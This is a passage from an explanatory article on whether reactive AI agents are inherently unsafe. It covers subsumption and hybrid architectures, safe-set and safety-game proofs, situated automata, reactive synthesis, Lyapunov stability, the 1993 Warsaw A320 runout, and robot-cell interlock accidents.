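# Are reactive AI agents inherently unsafe, and is logical deliberation safer?

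## Reactive agents, deliberative agents and what "unsafe" means

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a computer system that senses an environment and acts in it on its own to meet the objectives its designers set. Thermostats, autopilots and programs that file email are all agents. Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about how an agent should choose its actions. A reactive agent responds directly to what it senses. A deliberative agent keeps a symbolic description of the world and reasons over it before acting. The disagreement was first about speed, because early robots that reasoned were slow, but it soon extended to safety. Some researchers hold that a machine that acts without working out the consequences is inherently dangerous, however good its builders are, and that a safe agent must reason logically about harm. Others reply that careful design can make the reactions themselves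 safe.

Much of the argument turns on what "reactive" and "unsafe" mean, and writers have used both words in more than one sense.

### How each kind of agent chooses

Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines purely reactive agents mathematically. Let S be the set of states the environment can be in, and A the set of actions open to the agent. In general, an agent is a function from sequences of states to actions, S* → A, so its next action can depend on all the states so far. A purely reactive agent is a function S → A, so its action depends only on the present state. Wooldridge's example is a thermostat, which turns the heater off if the temperature is OK and on otherwise.

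A policy is a rule that gives an action for every input or state. An engineer can write one by hand, or a program can learn one through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In practice, an agent has only its sensor readings to act on, and two different states can produce the same reading. For example, a thermostat's temperature reading can be the same whether or not the room has a gas leak.

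The word "reactivity" can be misleading here. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey of the field, lists it among the traits of agents in general and defines it as responding to changes in good time, which a deliberative agent can also do if it is quick enough. The survey defines a deliberative agent as one that contains an explicit symbolic model of the world and makes its decisions by logical, or at least near-logical, reasoning over those symbols.

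In the purest case, which Wooldridge describes, the model is a database of logical sentences such as Open(valve221), and the agent also has a set of deduction rules. To choose an action, the agent goes through its possible actions in turn, trying to prove the sentence Do(a) for each action a, and performs the first one for which it finds a proof. If it finds none, it goes through the list again and takes the first action that it cannot prove to be forbidden. If it can prove that every action is forbidden, it does nothing. The second pass matters for safety because the agent treats an action as permitted when the rule prohibiting it is missing.

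Robots of the early 1980s used symbolic models in a fixed sequence. Sensor readings went into a world model, a planner searched for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal, and an execution system carried out the plan. Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that information flowed one way through these steps and that nearly all the research effort went into modelling and planning.

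In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986), a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead built the control system out of layers, each of which added some visible behaviour to the ones below. The bottom layer kept the robot from touching anything. One of its modules turned sonar readings into a map of nearby obstacles, another treated each obstacle as a source of repulsion and added up the forces, and a module named Runaway sent a turn command whenever the total became significant. A module named Collide sent a halt signal if anything lay dead ahead. The next layer made the robot wander by picking a new heading every ten seconds or so, which its Avoid module adjusted to steer away from obstacles. A further layer steered towards distant places that looked reachable. Brooks debugged the bottom layer thoroughly and then left it unchanged while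 adding the others.

The layers interact through suppression, with no central module to select between their commands. A wire from a higher module can end at the input of a lower one, and a signal on that wire replaces the usual messages for a set time. (Inhibition, by contrast, blocks a module's output without replacing it.) So when Avoid issues a command, it replaces Runaway's on the way to the motors. The lower layer keeps running, and if the upper layer produces nothing in time, the lower layer's commands get through again.

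Wooldridge's textbook version reverses Brooks's priorities, which matters for safety. His example, adapted from work by Luc Steels, is a vehicle that collects rock samples on a distant planet. Avoiding obstacles takes priority over everything else, so the vehicle changes direction whenever it detects one. Otherwise, if it has samples on board, it drops them at the base or heads for the base's radio signal. If it has none, it picks up any sample it detects, and when no other rule applies, it moves at random. In Brooks's wiring, a higher layer can override Runaway, so the robot's safety depends partly on whether Avoid does Runaway's job properly and partly on the halt wire, which the wandering layer leaves in place.

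### From reactive robots to hybrids

Reactive designs arose in the mid-1980s because robots that modelled the world and then planned kept failing in the same ways. According to Gat, the world could change while the planner was still working, which left the robot with an outdated plan. Or one step could go wrong, and the robot would carry out the remaining steps even though they no longer made sense. Roboticists called the result "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the machine to press its emergency stop. Reactive rules avoid the planning delay. Wooldridge calculates that even a naive program takes on the order of n² steps at worst to choose among n behaviours, and that hardware can make the choice in constant time.

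The new robots moved fast and rarely bumped into things, but they were hard to extend. The most ambitious was Herbert, which searched an office for soda cans. It was very unreliable, and Gat found no record of it ever completing the whole task without a fault. Tooth, a small robot from 1989 that collected styrofoam cups, ran dozens of trials without failing. Its higher layers passed advice to the lower ones instead of overriding them. However, giving Tooth a different task required rewriting its control program.

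Around 1990, at least three groups, working more or less independently, arrived at much the same remedy. They joined a fast reactive controller to a slow deliberative planner, with a third component between them that selected which reaction was active. An agent with both a reactive and a deliberative part is called a hybrid agent. *Deductive Reasoning Agents*, a set of lecture slides for Wooldridge's later textbook, dates symbolic reasoning from 1956, reactive agents from 1985 and hybrid agents from 1990.

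Designers of hybrid agents must decide which part takes priority when the reactive and deliberative parts conflict. They often favour the reactive part so that the agent can respond quickly to an emergency, but they need not do so in every case. The companion slides, *Reactive and Hybrid Architectures*, describe a hybrid named TouringMachines whose reactive layer has a rule for turning away from a kerb that is too close. The framework that mediates between its layers also has a rule that deletes a particular obstacle from what the reactive layer senses, so the reactive layer cannot respond to that obstacle.

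### Memory, prediction and logic

People discussing reactive agents often conflate three properties that can occur separately: having a memory, predicting the consequences of an action, and reasoning in logic.

Brooks's robot has a memory. Its modules are small machines that switch between a few internal states and can store data, and one of them keeps a running total of how far the robot has travelled. The robot is therefore not strictly reactive in Wooldridge's sense, although Wooldridge uses its architecture as the leading example of the reactive approach. Gat's classification is more useful here because it separates algorithms that hold no internal state, those that hold a record of the past, and those that hold predictions about the future. A smooth wall can deflect a sonar pulse so that the wall vanishes from the readings, and a robot with no memory may drive into it. A robot that remembers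 detecting the wall a moment ago can avoid it without predicting the outcome of any action.

An agent can also predict the consequences of its actions without reasoning in logic. A chess program, for example, can search several moves ahead and score each position without proving any theorems.

The opposite case bears more directly on safety. Wooldridge illustrates the theorem-proving agent with a cleaning robot on a grid of nine squares. One of its rules is

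In(0,0) ∧ Facing(north) ∧ ¬Dirt(0,0) → Do(forward)

Under this rule, if the robot is in the corner square, faces north and finds no dirt there, it should go forward. The robot has a symbolic model and decides by deduction, so it fully meets the definition of a deliberative agent. But none of its rules describes what will happen if it goes forward. Like the thermostat's rule, they link a description of the present to an action. Logical reasoning lets an agent foresee harm only if the logic includes statements about the effects of actions. A planner has such statements, but the definition of a deliberative agent does not require them.

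Prediction is therefore the best criterion for defining reactive agents. A reactive agent chooses each action directly from its current input, using fixed or learned rules, and does not predict consequences when it acts. It may store a little data. The boundary is still slightly blurred. Brooks describes the wandering layer as planning ahead a little, though its Avoid module combines present forces with a desired heading.

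The words "when it acts" matter too, because somebody may have done the predicting beforehand. In situated automata, an approach that the slides on reactive architectures describe, an engineer writes an exact specification of how the agent must behave, including what it must never do or must always keep true. A compiler then turns the specification into a circuit. All the reasoning takes place before the agent is switched on, and the circuit that runs afterwards is a reactive machine.

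### Two meanings of "safe"

In the stricter sense, an agent is safe if no possible run of the system reaches a harmful state. Wooldridge formalizes this by treating the environment as a function that takes a state and an action and returns the set of states that could follow, since the same action can have different results. A history is a sequence of states and actions that the agent and environment could produce together. An invariant is a property that holds in every such history. If a controller runs a nuclear reactor and no possible history includes an explosion, then the absence of explosions is an invariant of that controller in that reactor.

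The guarantee holds only for the controller in that particular reactor, and only if the environment was described correctly. It is also a far higher standard than a good record. Brooks reports that the physical robot ran for a number of hours without hitting fixed or moving obstacles, but those hours covered only a few of the many possible histories. He adds that the moving obstacles had deliberately been kept slow, and that a fast enough object or a cluttered enough room might cause a collision.

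This definition does not refer to the agent's internal workings. Wooldridge calls two agents behaviourally equivalent in an environment if they produce the same set of histories there, so a theorem prover and a lookup table that are equivalent in an environment are equally safe in it. Architecture matters because it limits which behaviours are possible. For every purely reactive agent, there is an equivalent agent that can use its history, but many agents that use their history have no purely reactive equivalent.

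In *The First Law of Robotics*, a paper on planning software, Weld and Etzioni (1994) use a narrower test, calling an agent safe if it guarantees not to disturb any of a list of conditions. The agent is responsible for harm it causes but not for harm that already existed, so it can pass even when the world around it is in a bad state.

The other meaning concerns what people can know about an agent. *Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!*, a 2002 paper from the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's symposium *Safe Learning Agents*, defines safe learning agents as those whose learned behaviour "can be predicted and analysed". An agent can be safe in one sense and unsafe in the other. A device that opens a gas valve every day at noon is predictable but dangerous, while a neural network whose workings nobody can follow may never hurt anyone. The two meanings are connected in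 practice because nobody can watch every possible history, so showing that none of them ends in harm requires analysing the agent. If an agent is too hard to analyse, its users have only the record of its past runs to go on.

### What "intrinsically unsafe" could mean

If reactive agents are intrinsically unsafe, the fault lies in the type of architecture, and good engineering cannot remove it. At least three different claims fit this description, and different evidence is relevant to each.

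- No reactive agent can be safe. A single counterexample refutes this, and a thermostat on a heater too weak to burn anything will do, unless the claim covers only settings where the agent could do real damage.
- Nobody can show that a reactive agent is safe. This allows that some reactive agents may in fact be harmless and denies that anyone could establish it. A working method of proof would refute it, and a long run without accidents would not.
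- No reactive agent can be safe when nobody has fixed its tasks and users in advance. Proofs about a robot with one job leave this untouched. Tooth, reliable at collecting cups and useless for anything else without a rewrite, shows where the difficulty lies.

Hardly anyone defends the blanket claim that no reactive agent can be safe. Weld and Etzioni object more narrowly that engineers would have to rework a reactive agent for each new goal and each user's idea of harm. *Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!* leans towards the claim that nobody can show such agents to be safe, although it criticises learning without symbols, including reinforcement learning, and recommends logic-based learning instead. On the other side, Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a learning agent a set of controllers that remain safe however it switches among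 them. Bryson and Hauser (2002), in *What Monkeys See and Don't Do*, call choosing actions by look-up a popular strategy for safe behaviour and say the danger lies in unlimited learning. Yang, Marra and colleagues, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, take a middle position by keeping the learned agent and adding a shield, a component that engineers derive from a logical specification to stop the agent's unsafe actions.

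## How a reactive agent can be proved safe

For decades, control engineers and computer scientists have had a method for proving that a reactive agent is safe. Before the agent runs, its designer works out where each action could lead and gives the agent only actions that cannot end in harm.

### Safety by induction

Let τ(s, a) be the set of states that could follow action a in state s, allowing for events such as a gust of wind or a slipping wheel. Let π be the agent's policy, so that π(s) is its action in state s. A safe set S is a set of states that contains no harmful state and that the agent can always remain inside. To prove the agent safe, the designer has to establish two facts:

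- The agent starts in S.
- For every state s in S, all the states in τ(s, π(s)) are in S too.

The rest of the proof is by induction. If the agent is in S after n steps, the second fact puts it in S after n + 1 steps, whatever the environment does. Since the agent starts in S, it is in S at every step, and since S contains no harmful state, the harm never happens. The designer therefore has to check only single steps to prove safety for runs of any length.

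A state can be harmless now and still lie outside every safe set. A car heading for a wall one metre away at 100 kilometres an hour has not crashed, but no action can prevent the crash. Control engineers call a set of states controlled invariant if the system can always remain inside it, and robustly controlled invariant if it can do so despite any permitted disturbance. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) defines safety for mobile robots in these terms, so a robot that is currently clear of every obstacle may still be unsafe.

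### Finding the largest safe set

A designer could guess a safe set and check it, but an algorithm can find the largest one. Ehlers and Moldovan (2012), in *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games*, describe the problem as a game in which the agent chooses its moves and the environment chooses its own. The procedure is short:

1. Start with all the harmless states.
2. Remove every state from which no action is sure to lead to a state that is still in the set.
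3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

After i rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which the agent can avoid harm for at least i steps. *GenSys* (2021), which presents a tool for such calculations, proves this by induction. If there are finitely many states, the procedure must stop, because every round except the last removes at least one. Each remaining state has an action that is sure to keep the agent inside the set, so the result is a safe set.

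The remaining set is also the largest safe set, because the algorithm never removes a member of any safe set. In any round that begins with all of a safe set's members present, each member has an action that is sure to lead to one of them, so the algorithm keeps them all. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions, a classical result that *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) restates. If the algorithm removes the agent's starting state, no agent of any kind can guarantee safety from there.

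The best argument for reactive agents is that, when an agent observes the full state, a lookup table can guarantee as much safety as a theorem prover with unlimited time. Suppose that some agent, with any amount of memory and reasoning power, can guarantee safety from a state s. Then s belongs to the largest safe set, and some action in s is sure to keep the agent inside that set. How the agent reached s makes no difference, because what can happen next depends only on s and the action. Looking ahead would not help either, since the algorithm has already accounted for every possible future from s. Ehlers and Moldovan note that whenever a player of such a game has a winning strategy, it also has one that depends only on the current position.

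The argument assumes that harm depends only on the present state. But some safety requirements refer to the past, such as that a pump must not run twice in an hour, and the agent needs a record of past events to meet them. *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (2022) shows that this record needs to distinguish two pasts only if they leave different futures permissible. If the record is included in the state, a memoryless rule is enough again. Agents that observe only part of the state also need memory, and *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to the possible contents of that memory.

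### A cart near an edge

A cart on a straight track has speed v and d cells left before an edge. At each step it changes v by −1, 0 or +1 and then moves v cells. It cannot reverse, and its top speed is 5. It goes over the edge if d falls below 0.

The algorithm starts with every state in which d is at least 0, so the required distance at speed 3 is initially 0. In the first round, a cart at speed 3 can at best brake to 2, which moves it two cells. The algorithm therefore removes the speed-3 states with d = 0 and d = 1, raising the required distance to 2. The same round raises the required distance at speed 2 from 0 to 1.

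The second round removes the state v = 3, d = 2. Braking takes the cart to v = 2, d = 0, which the first round removed, and its other options take it over the edge. The distance required at speed 3 therefore rises to 3. It stays there because from v = 3, d = 3, the cart can brake to speed 2 with one cell left, then to speed 1 with none left, and then stop.

In general, a cart that brakes at every step from speed v covers

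(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = v(v − 1)/2

cells before it stops. It cannot stop in less, so the largest safe set consists of the states in which d is at least v(v − 1)/2.

If the cart's next speed is w, it will move w cells and must then have at least w(w − 1)/2 cells left, so it may choose w only if d is at least w(w + 1)/2. The table gives the resulting limits.

| Speed v | State is in the safe set if d is at least | Cart may hold its speed if d is at least | Cart may speed up if d is at least |
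|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | never |

A moving cart in the safe set may always brake. To use the table, it compares a distance reading with a number, without calculating where braking would take it. An agent that predicted only one step ahead would be less safe than one using the table, which makes the cart brake in time. At v = 2 and d = 2, the predicting agent could hold its speed, since the next state has d = 0 and is harmless, but one step later it would go over the edge whatever it did.

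The table often permits more than one action, so the cart can still pursue a task. Ehlers and Moldovan call the full list of permitted actions the most permissive winning strategy, and every safe memoryless policy takes its actions from that list.

Disturbances make the requirements stricter. If the track is slippery, the cart can slide one extra cell on any step in which it moves. The algorithm runs as before, but with two possible results for each such step, and the required distance at speed 3 rises from 3 to 5. If the wind can also push a stationary cart one cell towards the edge at every step, then on a track of finite length each round removes more states until none are left.

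The same thing happens in systems whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, study systems of the form

x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k

where x is the state, u the controller's input and w a disturbance of limited size. They apply the removal procedure to regions of states, and if the region that remains is ever empty, no controller can keep the system within its limits. They also derive formulas for a disturbance size that guarantees this outcome. For systems that drift away from balance when left alone, the critical size depends mainly on how fast they drift. Deliberation would not help, because the results rule out every controller, even one that knows the exact state.

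Engineers also use such sets to certify controllers. *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026) concerns a type of controller whose designers solve the optimization problem in advance and store the answer as regions, each with a simple formula. On board, the controller only finds the region that contains its current state and applies that region's formula. When the largest safe set takes too much computation to find, quicker formulas give a smaller one. A smaller set still supports the induction, but it makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

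### Situated automata

In the cart example, the designer needs only arithmetic. Robots have too many possible inputs to list by hand. In the 1980s, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, at the research institute SRI International, developed situated automata, in which a compiler turns a specification into a circuit.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein began by defining what it means for a machine to have information. In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990), a variable x in the machine carries the information that p if p is true in every state of the world in which x has its present value. For example, a bumper switch that is on carries the information that the robot is touching something, provided that nothing else can turn it on. The machine does not need to store a sentence about touching. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling,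 1986) had shown that a definition of this kind obeys a standard logic of knowledge without any stored formulas. The definition requires certainty, since a switch that could give even one faulty reading would not carry the information. Teleos Research, a company that Rosenschein founded in 1988 and Kaelbling joined, extended the theory to probabilistic information.

Kaelbling created a language called Gapps for specifying how an agent chooses actions. The designer states a goal and supplies rules that reduce goals to simpler ones. A goal can be to perform an action, to achieve a condition or to maintain one. An action counts as a correct step towards maintaining a condition p if taking it when p is true guarantees that p will also be true at the next instant, which is the inductive step of the safety proof.

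The compiler turns the goal and the rules into a list of conditions, each paired with an action, and wires the list into a circuit that outputs the action for the first true condition. To combine two goals, it pairs each entry from one list with each entry from the other and keeps the pairs whose actions are compatible. *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988) reports a proof that the compiler is correct, meaning that whenever one of the conditions holds, its action is a correct step towards the goal. The circuit produces an output on every cycle, so its reaction time is fixed. A separate perception component stores whatever the robot has to remember, so the action component has no memory.

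Kaelbling and Rosenschein illustrate priorities with a robot that must not crash, must get a block into a certain room and should not bother people, in that order of importance. They compare such priorities to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. If the block is in a corner, the robot cannot get into position to push it without touching a wall, so it gives up the least important goal and asks a person to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing. The compiler did all the symbolic work beforehand, although the robot seems to weigh its duties as it acts.

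The compiler does not guarantee that the agent will always have a correct step available. Suppose the cart's designer requires only that d stay at or above 0. At v = 3 and d = 2, braking is a correct step, because d will be 0 at the next instant. After that, no correct step exists, and the circuit can only output the error signal that Gapps reserves for situations its conditions do not cover. The designer should have required d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, but the basic compiler does not derive this condition. Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe an extension that partly addresses this problem. Given a description of what each action does, the compiler works backwards from a goal to the situations from which the agent can reach it, and stores an action for each.

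### Reactive synthesis

Reactive synthesis, a problem the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957, automates more of the design. The user supplies a list of inputs, a list of outputs and a specification in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The synthesis program returns a circuit that satisfies the specification for every possible sequence of inputs, or reports that none exists. This report is useful for safety because the designer learns before building anything that the requirements are impossible to meet.

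*Natural Synthesis* (2026) describes a detector that monitors 27 clients. Its output may come on only when every client has signalled since the output was last on. The finished circuit keeps one bit for each client, switches the output on when all 27 bits are set and then clears them. A circuit that never switched its output on would also satisfy the restriction on when the output may come on, so the specification also requires the output to come on eventually if all the clients signal.

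Many synthesis programs translate the specification into a game between the circuit and its environment. If the specification only lists things that must never happen, these programs can solve the game by removing states, as in the cart example. The removal is quick relative to the size of the game, but a short specification can produce an enormous game. When the specification is written in linear temporal logic, as it usually is, the synthesis problem is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time grows as an exponential of an exponential of the specification's length. Partly for this reason, industry has made little use of reactive synthesis.

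Many practical cases are much easier than the worst case. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) ran ltlsynt, the synthesis tool that won the field's 2025 competition, on 433 specifications known to have solutions. It produced circuits for 396 of them, in 4.6 seconds on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 229 with one attempt at each, in the better of two output formats.

Language models soon did better. ltlsynt solved 1,297 of the 1,586 specifications in the full competition set, which includes some that are impossible to satisfy. In *Natural Synthesis*, GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 at the first attempt. The researchers ran each answer through a model checker, a program that examines every possible execution of a circuit and returns a counterexample if any execution breaks the specification. After two rounds of repairs based on these counterexamples, the total reached 1,467.

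A circuit from ltlsynt is correct by construction, while one from a language model has no guarantee until it passes the model checker. If the checker is sound, a circuit that passes is safe regardless of what designed it, so even an unreliable designer can produce a provably safe reactive agent. With their tool *sweap*, Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman (2026) extend synthesis to systems whose variables can take infinitely many integer values.

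### Stability as a certificate for robots

Synthesis proves that a circuit meets its specification, but not that the specified behaviour will work in the physical world. Chris Harper, a doctoral researcher at the University of the West of England, stressed this point after an email debate among safety engineers in autumn 2000. His paper *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* proposed judging robots built from reactive behaviours, like those of Brooks, by their stability.

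Harper's main tool was the Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that falls as the system approaches its target, like the height of a ball settling in a bowl. Because the number never rises, the system cannot leave the set of states whose numbers are at or below its current one. If none of those states is harmful, the safety induction applies. Engineers normally use Lyapunov functions to analyse an existing controller, but Harper wanted to choose the function first and derive each of the robot's behaviours from it.

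The guarantee holds as long as disturbances stay within a bound. Harper suggested using historical records to estimate how often disturbances would exceed that bound and cause even a faultless robot to fail. He saw little point in reducing the robot's internal failure rate below about a tenth of the rate of these environmental failures.

Harper therefore disagreed with a convention in aviation. European guidance allowed each potentially catastrophic system failure a probability of at most one in a billion per flying hour. The figure came from a rate of about one fatal accident per million flying hours. System failures caused about a tenth of those accidents, and the guidance divided that share among roughly a hundred possible failures. Harper objected that the calculation assumes a human pilot who deals with the weather and everything else outside the aircraft. He thought it was an open question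 whether a machine that took over that role could ever meet the standard.

Harper had tested his design method only in simulations of a cart balancing a pole, and he wrote that it was not yet properly validated. He advised anyone building a product at the time to leave AI out or else isolate it behind conventional safety components, and to withdraw from the project if neither was possible. Proofs about separate behaviours also do not cover a robot that alternates between them, because switching between two stable controllers can produce an unstable system.

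### The Warsaw accident

Harper gives Lufthansa flight 2904 as an example of a sound decision that ended in disaster. The Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993, and two people died. In his account, the aircraft's weight rested unevenly on its wheels, so the braking system held back the wheel brakes and the spoilers, the wing panels that destroy lift after landing. He considered this correct, since uneven braking could have swung the aircraft off the side of the runway. He mainly blamed air traffic control for giving the pilots the wrong wind information.

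The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) differs on several points. The spoilers could extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required both shock absorbers to be compressed. The wheel brakes depended on wheel speed, not weight.

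The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and added about 20 knots to their approach speed. At touchdown they had a tailwind of 18 knots, against a limit of 10. The right wheels touched the wet runway 770 metres from its start. The left landing gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and only then did the spoilers and reverse thrust unlock. The wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

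The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and said that features of the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual had affected their actions. The tower's wind data was out of date, as Harper said, but the commission did not list that among the causes. The cockpit displays had shown the tailwind, and the crew could still have broken off the landing. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) reanalysed the findings and concluded that the commission's list of causes left out fundamental factors mentioned in the body of its report.

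Kaelbling and Rosenschein's definition of information helps explain what went wrong with the braking logic. Two compressed shock absorbers carry the information that the aircraft is on the ground, but an uncompressed one does not carry the information that it is flying, because a fast aircraft can touch down while its wings still support most of its weight. The rule seems to have guarded against spoilers and reverse thrust deploying in the air, and it worked for that, but it did not protect against running out of runway. The manual's landing distances addressed that danger but included no figures for tailwinds above 10 knots.

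Harper's general point still holds after the corrections, since a system can end in a harmful state even when its rule works exactly as the designers intended. His claim that the design had no flaw is harder to accept. The commission estimated that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway, and it had covered 755 metres between first touching the runway and the spoilers unlocking. Earlier braking might well have saved it, if the brakes could have gripped with so little weight on the wheels. The pilots could not override the lock, and the commission advised Airbus to study an emergency override. An override would reduce one danger but weaken the protection against another. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile is a question about the specification, which a proof of the existing rule could not settle.

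### The conditions of the proof

The proof depends first on a correct model. The set τ(s, a) must include everything that can happen. If ice sometimes stops the cart's brakes from working, a proof based on a table that ignores ice does not show that the cart is safe on icy days. No calculation can establish that a model is complete. Harper, following the philosopher Karl Popper, treats a theory of how a machine behaves in the world as a hypothesis that has merely survived its tests so far.

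The guarantee also holds only if disturbances stay within the bound that the designer assumed. Larger disturbances do not always cause harm, but the proof no longer rules it out. The agent must observe the full state, or its sensor error must have a known limit. If the cart's sensor may read one cell too high, the designer can subtract one cell from every reading, but cannot correct for an error of unknown size this way.

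Finally, the specification must stay fixed. The cart's table covers one edge and one kind of harm. If somebody leaves a box on the track, or decides that the cart must also slow down near people, the designer has to run the algorithm again. Deliberative agents also plan with a model, so they depend just as much on correct models and bounded disturbances. But a change of specification is a bigger problem for a reactive agent, because it cannot work out a new table while it runs.

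## What reactive agents cannot guard against

### A new rule for every goal and every user

Weld and Etzioni objected that engineers must rework a reactive agent for each goal and each user's notion of harm. A general-purpose agent should handle many goals, so this could mean a great deal of work.

A designer can avoid some of this work by making the goal or the notion of harm an input to the rule. The cart in the previous section compares its distance from the edge with a number. If the sensor instead measures the distance to the nearest edge or stationary object, the same table also protects a box left on the track. If some users also want the cart to move at speed 1 or less near people, the designer can add a sensor for people and a switch, and calculate one table for each switch position. Deleting the fast actions from the old table would not be enough, because the cart has to start braking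 before it reaches the people. Each further yes-or-no setting can double the number of tables, so ten settings may require 1,024 tables.

*AnySafe* (2025) applies the same idea to robots that learn from camera images. The system takes the user's constraint as input while the robot runs, and counts a situation as a failure if the situation's learned representation is similar enough to the constraint. It uses a learned model to predict the state that will follow a proposed action and then scores that state, so it is not strictly reactive.

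The other reply is to generate a new rule automatically. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* presents a tool that solved 29 of 30 control problems, either by producing a safe rule or by proving that none exists. Its median time was 15.6 seconds. At that speed, supporting a new user requires some computing time and the effort of writing an exact specification. A deliberative agent needs that specification too. But the reactive agent has no rule for the new requirement until the computation ends, and larger problems can take far longer.

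Both replies work only for harms that the agent's inputs and model can represent. For example, neither protects a user who objects to noise if the cart's designer never modelled noise.

### The closed door

A machine inside a fence senses only whether the door is closed. The door can be closed when the enclosure is empty or when somebody is inside, and a rule without memory must give the same action in both cases. If that action is to start, the machine can injure the person inside, so it is safe only if it never starts.

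*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), a survey, notes that an agent can sometimes make up for a lack of memory by choosing its actions at random. This can help the agent reach a goal eventually, but it does not prevent unsafe actions. A machine with a 1% chance of starting each time it checks the door has a 63% chance of starting within 100 checks, whether or not the enclosure is empty.

One stored bit is enough if the door also has a sensor that registers people going in and out. The bit is 1 if someone has entered and not left, and 0 otherwise. The machine starts only if the door is closed and the bit is 0. If the enclosure starts empty with the bit at 0, the bit stays correct after every entry and exit, and the induction from the previous section proves the machine safe. Adding memory and a sensor to keep it up to date makes the machine safe without any logical reasoning or prediction.

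The repair works only if no more than one person is inside at a time. If two workers go in and one comes out, the bit returns to 0 while the other is still inside. To handle this case, the machine needs to count the people inside.

Factories face this problem. HSE's *Hierarchy of risk reduction measures*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that a simple interlocked gate stops the machine when opened, but someone could close it by mistake and start the machine with a worker inside. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* reports such a death. On 2 December 2024, an 18-year-old walked into a robot's enclosure to clean a sensor, which stopped the robot. A coworker who did not know he was there then reset the robot from the control panel.

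The regulator's better option uses two keys. The worker takes one from the control panel, which stops the machine, and uses it to release a second key that opens the gate. The worker keeps the gate key while inside, and nobody can restart the machine until that key is back in its lock. The missing key therefore serves the same purpose as the stored bit. HSE's *Locking devices* adds that if several people may be working out of each other's sight, each may need a key.

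Memory is only as reliable as the sensor that updates it. *Working with robots*, by Etherton and Collins of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, describes two deaths in which the victims had entered a robot's work zone during automatic operation. An interlocked gate was supposed to be the only way in, and opening it would have stopped the robot. A memory bit set by the gate would not protect anyone who got in another way.

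Some tasks require an agent to remember a number. In an example from *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, a robot moves one unit per step towards a wall seven units away. The wall has two openings, at heights 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. The robot starts at an unknown height between 0 and 6 and can rise or sink by up to one unit per step. It gets its only height reading from a beacon one unit from the start. The reading is exactly one unit too high or too low, and the robot doesn't know which.

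Without memory, the robot can use the reading only for the move it makes at the beacon. If two such robots start at heights 0 and 6, each can adjust by at most 1 there. Their other moves are identical, so they reach the wall at least 4 units apart. The openings span only 3 units, so at least one robot crashes. With memory, the robot can store the reading, add each later move to it and steer the total to 1.5. Its true height is then 0.5 or 2.5, and it passes safely without determining which, because there is an opening at both.

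*Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) describes a general method for such problems. The agent keeps track of the set of states it could be in and chooses an action that is safe in all of them. However, n states can form up to 2ⁿ sets, so 20 states can require a table with about a million entries. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) examines how much performance an agent loses if it has only B bits of memory, defined as the gap between the best possible performance and the best that any B-bit controller can achieve. One bit closes that gap for the machine behind the door if there is only one worker and the entry sensor is reliable.

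Neither memory nor prediction can replace a missing sensor. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter, trained in a learned model of the world, was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter failed in 17 of 20 trials when it had only an ordinary camera, but succeeded in every trial when it also had an infrared camera.

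Poor information can also make an agent overcautious. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared filters that block a planner's unsafe moves. Filters that relied on representations learned for planning blocked many safe actions and kept the planner from reaching most of its goals. A filter that used a representation learned separately for safety prevented most collisions and let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter.

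### Plans for every situation

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers proposed that a planner should work out in advance an action for each situation a robot might meet. He called the result a universal plan. In his example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders by and sometimes knocks them over. Whatever the baby does, the robot looks up its next action in the plan.

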